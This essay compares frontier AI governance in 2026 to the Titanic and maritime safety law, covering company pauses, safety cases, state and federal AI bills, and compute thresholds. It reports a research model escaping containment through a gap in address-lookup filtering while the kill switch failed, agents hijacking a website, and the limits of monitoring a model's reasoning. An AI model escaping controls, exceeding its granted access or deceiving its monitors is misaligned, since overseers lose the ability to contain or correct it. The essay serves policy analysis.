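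Anthropic's case against pausing in August 2026 has a similar structure. The company pointed to a 186-page risk report and, according to The Next Web, said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic may be right about its safeguards, but its argument, like the argument from watertight compartments, does not account for what happens if they fail.

OpenAI's measures come closer to the several independent protections Mersey wanted. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security to limit what a model can reach. OpenAI designed its network controls so that a single breach would not let a model onto the internet. It estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running it.

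These protections failed within weeks. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and escaped from its restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed. The *Titanic*'s lifeboats are a fair comparison because the crew had never properly practised using them, and an emergency measure that nobody has tested under realistic conditions may not work when people need it.

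OpenAI then rebuilt the system. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which the company introduced on 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that OpenAI could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. The monitoring rules OpenAI published in August aimed for an alert within 30 minutes and gave staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. Under the November rules, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which shortens the response to the most obvious danger.

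The protections may also be less independent than they look. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its monitoring relies partly on reading a model's reasoning, but Pachocki has said this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. If the defending models shared a flaw with the models they were watching, several protections could fail together. The *Titanic*'s compartments failed in a similar way, as water from each one spilled into the next.

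OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. To write one, a company would at least have to state what it is relying on, which the Atlantic captains never had to do.

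### Warnings and changes of course

The *Titanic*'s officers responded to the ice warnings by telling the lookouts to watch carefully, and Captain Smith did not slow down. OpenAI, by contrast, slowed its work in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. After the September escape, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company said the new security requirements had already caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

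The pauses were short, however, and came after safeguards had failed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic in August that "neither is stopping". OpenAI also kept releasing models. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and released the model two days later.

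Staff have given broader warnings by resigning. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June over concerns similar to Coxon's, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring, alignment and security standards must stay ahead of the risks, and that it had temporarily slowed scaling to meet those standards. The pauses support this account, but a temporary slowdown does not answer Coxon's charge that the company is racing towards superintelligence.

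Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shares Coxon's fears but has stayed. Axios quotes his personal estimate that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He and Coxon therefore disagree mainly about whether to keep working for a company that is adding to the danger.

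If safety staff have little influence, it makes sense for them to leave, because their departure deprives the companies of skilled people with little harm to safety. But if they helped bring about OpenAI's pauses, their departure could make the next pause less likely.

### Objections to the comparison

Unlike White Star in its brochure, AI leaders do not call their technology unsinkable. The Washington Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that handling the risks "is something that could go very wrong". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of catastrophic consequences at 25 per cent. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at several AI companies are planning for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack.

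A company can admit a danger and still race towards it. The officers on the *Titanic*'s bridge knew they might meet ice that night and kept up their speed, so they resemble today's AI companies more than the people who wrote the brochure do. Talking about a danger can even replace acting on it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits.

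Apollo is also an awkward model of safety. A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, and the programme was a race against the Soviet Union. When Business Insider raised Apollo's safety failings, Saunders replied that nobody could develop a new technology with "zero risk" and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps". NASA's response to the fire arguably helps his case. It flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and it still reached the Moon before the Soviet Union. OpenAI paused training twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days, although after much less serious accidents.

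Saunders's contrast leaves out a difference in who bears the risk. Apollo's astronauts volunteered, but most people whom an AI disaster might harm have not agreed to the risk. Saunders addressed this elsewhere, in a rule for high-risk decisions that Marcus quotes. It forbids imposing significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit".

The most serious difficulty with the comparison is that some AI failures may have no equivalent of a lifeboat. Society can prepare for a cyberattack on banks or power stations by repairing software and keeping backups. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. A company could not shut down such agents with a halt order, which works only on computers the company controls. Human extinction would leave no survivors to help.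 This objection weakens the part of the comparison about lifeboats but strengthens the part about speed. A ship that cannot carry lifeboats has more reason to slow down near ice, and delaying a release, which Saunders counted as a lifeboat, may be the main protection available.

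## Whether binding AI rules will come only after a catastrophe

A company can delay its own release, but only a law can make its competitors wait too. Many people who want such laws doubt that governments will pass them in time. The history of the *Titanic* seems to support their doubt, since governments signed the first international convention on safety at sea less than two years after the sinking.

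The strong form of the claim is that governments will not bind AI companies until a catastrophe forces them to. A weaker form is that a disaster brings rules sooner, though they can also come without one. If the strong form is true, any binding AI laws being drafted today will pass only after a catastrophe.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, said in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* that only a disaster comparable to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident could jolt world leaders into acting. He added that the head of one AI company had privately called such a disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quoted a milder prediction by the forecaster Nate Silver. He thought, with only medium confidence,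 that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would very quickly change which policies were politically possible.

### Rules at sea before the *Titanic*

Binding rules at sea existed before the *Titanic*, which sailed under the 1894 lifeboat scale. Two later measures, both from 1910, are a better test of whether such rules come only after a catastrophe.

In September 1910, governments meeting in Brussels signed a convention on collisions between ships. No single disaster prompted it. Maritime lawyers had worked for years to get courts in different countries to divide the losses from a collision in the same way. The convention also required each captain to help the other ship after a collision if he could do so without seriously endangering his own. But it dealt mostly with who paid after an accident, so it is weak evidence that governments will impose costly precautions before a disaster.

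As a precaution, the American wireless law of June 1910 required ships carrying 50 or more people on longer voyages from American ports to have a radio and a skilled operator. The law followed an accident in January 1909, when the *Florida* struck White Star's *Republic* in fog off Nantucket. The *Republic*'s operator called for help by wireless, and rescuers came. Congress was therefore reacting to an accident, but one in which only a handful of people died and the new technology had visibly worked. Congress did not require a continuous radio watch until July 1912, three months after the *Californian*'s only operator had gone to bed while his ship was within reach of the *Titanic*.

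The wireless law fits the weak form of the claim, since a minor accident led to a rule that was improved after a catastrophe. The treaties fit it less well. In December 1911, about 15 months after the Brussels convention was signed, Britain passed an Act to apply it. Britain never applied the 1914 safety convention, even though that convention followed 1,500 deaths. War and cost each explain part of the difference. The Brussels rule for dividing losses did not require shipowners to rebuild their ships or hire more crew.

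Drug regulation supports the weak form better. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies and led Congress to require rigorous trials of new drugs. Almost all of those babies were born outside the United States, whose regulators had never approved thalidomide for sale, so a government can evidently learn from a disaster in another country.

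### AI law in December 2026

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before any AI catastrophe, so the claim that binding rules will come only after one is already false in Europe. Eguiluz and colleagues present the Act as a response to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot foresee a technology's harms early on, but by the time the harms are obvious the technology is hard to change. According to The Framework (2026), an AI policy newsletter, the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

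Several American states have also acted. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments narrowed the definition of a large developer by setting a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In July, Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) described Illinois's new law as the strongest in the country.

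These state laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure, and each company still writes its own safety plan. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

The reporting rules may be more valuable than they look. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the definition of a critical safety incident in the California and New York laws includes a model using deception to evade its developer's controls. A company may therefore have to report a failure that has hurt nobody. If Atlantic captains had been required to report close calls with ice, the Board of Trade might have had better evidence than a count of casualties.

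Congress has passed no comparable law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three main proposals on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require:

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations verify safety; no binding federal safety standards |
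| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, models must meet government standards, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Some rules may arrive faster without Congress. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and a report commissioned by California's governor recommends letting the state order emergency shutdowns.

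Washington's attitude changed without a catastrophe. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Before that, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. A bipartisan group introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

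Smaller incidents had less immediate effect. In early September, news broke that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found legislators occupied with other matters and the Senate still in recess. The two strongest bills appeared within three months, so the warnings may have had a delayed effect. They have not yet led to a federal statute, and this record cannot show whether a disaster would lead to one.

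### The European delay and the British one

The EU's experience also shows that a government can pass a rule early and then delay it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and healthcare, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July had moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

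The EU's delay resembles Britain's treatment of the 1914 convention, which ministers postponed until a new treaty replaced it. But British ministers could postpone the convention repeatedly by order, while the EU had to pass new legislation, which set fixed dates. The European Commission also explained that the technical standards companies needed were late, whereas the British orders gave no specific reason. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, stayed in force.

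The EU also has less reason to fear foreign competition, a concern that may have discouraged Britain. The AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so European developers do not face stricter rules there than their foreign rivals. They could still be at a disadvantage elsewhere.

The two cases would be more alike if the EU postponed the dates again. Even then, Britain's example would be a poor argument for waiting until a disaster makes politicians serious, because Britain delayed after a disaster had already happened.

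### Size as a stand-in for danger

An early rule can still be a bad one. The lifeboat scale used a ship's size as a stand-in for danger and went out of date as ships grew. Several AI laws run a similar risk by using a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the thresholds then in law and in proposals for treaties. The main ones, with the later state laws added, are:

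| Law or proposal | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Due in January 2027 |
| President Biden's Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Four proposals for international agreements | 10²¹ to 10²⁵ | Not adopted |

The proposals alone differ by a factor of 10,000, so researchers plainly do not agree on where danger begins.

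Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for choosing which models deserve closer scrutiny, not as a direct measure of danger. More training computation tends to produce a more capable model, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Computation is also practical to monitor because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. The alternatives are harder to use because there is no standard measure of training data quality, and developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before they train it.

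Critics such as Sara Hooker reply that the link between computation and capability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, then within three and a half years a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵. Some thresholds also leave out computation used after the main training run or while a model works on a task, although both can make it more capable.

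The boat scale went out of date because it required no more lifeboats on the largest liners than on a ship of 10,000 tons. A compute threshold goes out of date differently. It will always cover very large AI models, but it may miss a small, efficient and dangerous one. It would fail as the boat scale did if a law imposed the same fixed precautions on every model above the threshold, however powerful. A law can avoid this by using the threshold to decide which models to test and basing the precautions on the results.

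Mersey recommended basing lifeboat requirements on the number of people on board, but AI regulators have no measure that simple. Scholefield and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as an immature science in which a change of wording can alter the result. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with a model's help. Until such tests exist, regulators have good reason to keep compute thresholds as a first check.

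Governments also need to revise the thresholds in their AI rules. The AI Act makes the EU's AI Office responsible for this. It also lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and lets developers argue that a model above it does not. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but legislators have to adopt them. Heim and Koessler propose revising thresholds every couple of months. A duty to review guarantees little by itself. The Board of Trade began reviewing its lifeboat requirements in 1911 but had not changed them when the *Titanic* sailed.

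### SOLAS as a model for an AI treaty

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists SOLAS among several models for international AI governance, alongside agreements on nuclear safety, climate, trade and health. Its co-leads came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. The paper takes common technical standards, accident investigation and regular audits from shipping and aviation. It does not recommend copying any of these systems, because AI can change and spread across many sectors at once.

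The World Internet Conference also points out that international negotiations take years, while AI changes within months or weeks. The 1974 version of SOLAS offers a partial solution called tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless an agreed number of countries object. The International Maritime Organization's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* credits this procedure with the convention's many updates since then. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to revise a compute threshold. It would not make the first agreement quicker, however, and the 1974 convention itself took more than five years to come into force.

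Ship inspection would be harder to adapt to AI. A ship has to enter a port, where officials can examine it, but a trained model is a file that people can copy across borders. Chips and data centres are easier to find. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would use a compute threshold to decide which developers need oversight, and would require audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would be a much stronger check than the 1914 convention, under which each government certified its own ships.

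### Whether a first disaster would leave time to learn

Every version of SOLAS depended on survivors, witnesses and governments that could study what had gone wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI might not allow this. The institute's researchers expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field. On this view, a policy of learning from disaster would not work because the first failure of such a system could leave no survivors.

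A series of smaller disasters might still give warning, but the institute expects AI to pass through the range of human ability quickly. Its example is Go, where programs went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. This explains how someone could call a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case. The disaster would have to be large enough to frighten governments but small enough that they could still respond, and nobody can count on an accident of that size.

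The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to spread. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes these claims, including the idea that control would be enough without alignment.

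Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than wait for a disaster. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they cite computer worms, which once spread almost unopposed. Companies responded by improving their software, paying people who reported flaws and releasing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

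They also argue that restricting access to powerful models is brittle, because competitors catch up within months and one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the whole system. This is a serious objection to relying on release controls alone, much as Mersey objected to relying on watertight compartments alone. They accept that some measures of this kind could help, and their objection has less force against a delay that gives defenders time to prepare. Their case for resilience assumes that society will still be functioning after an attack or accident and able to recover, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts.

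Small incidents cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides can expect them. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would gain support if defenders kept finding failures early and repairing them, even as models became much more capable. The 2026 escapes at OpenAI fit that pattern so far, since the company stopped them and rebuilt its controls. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite AI's slow effect on employment, but this is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, an attacker does not have to wait for businesses to adopt AI.

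Evidence for the institute's view would include failures that become harder to detect as models improve, or progress too fast for defenders to follow, and there are signs of both. Irwin reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models. According to Hashim and colleagues, a report suggested by November that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's AI development. They also quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. None of this proves that a first failure would be final, but conclusive proof would come too late to act on.

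Acting early also has risks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that each new restriction could lead to another, until governments control which AI research and products people can publish. Transparency requirements, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers avoid most of that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people on both sides support these measures, but in May the two were still waiting for concrete federal action on any of them.
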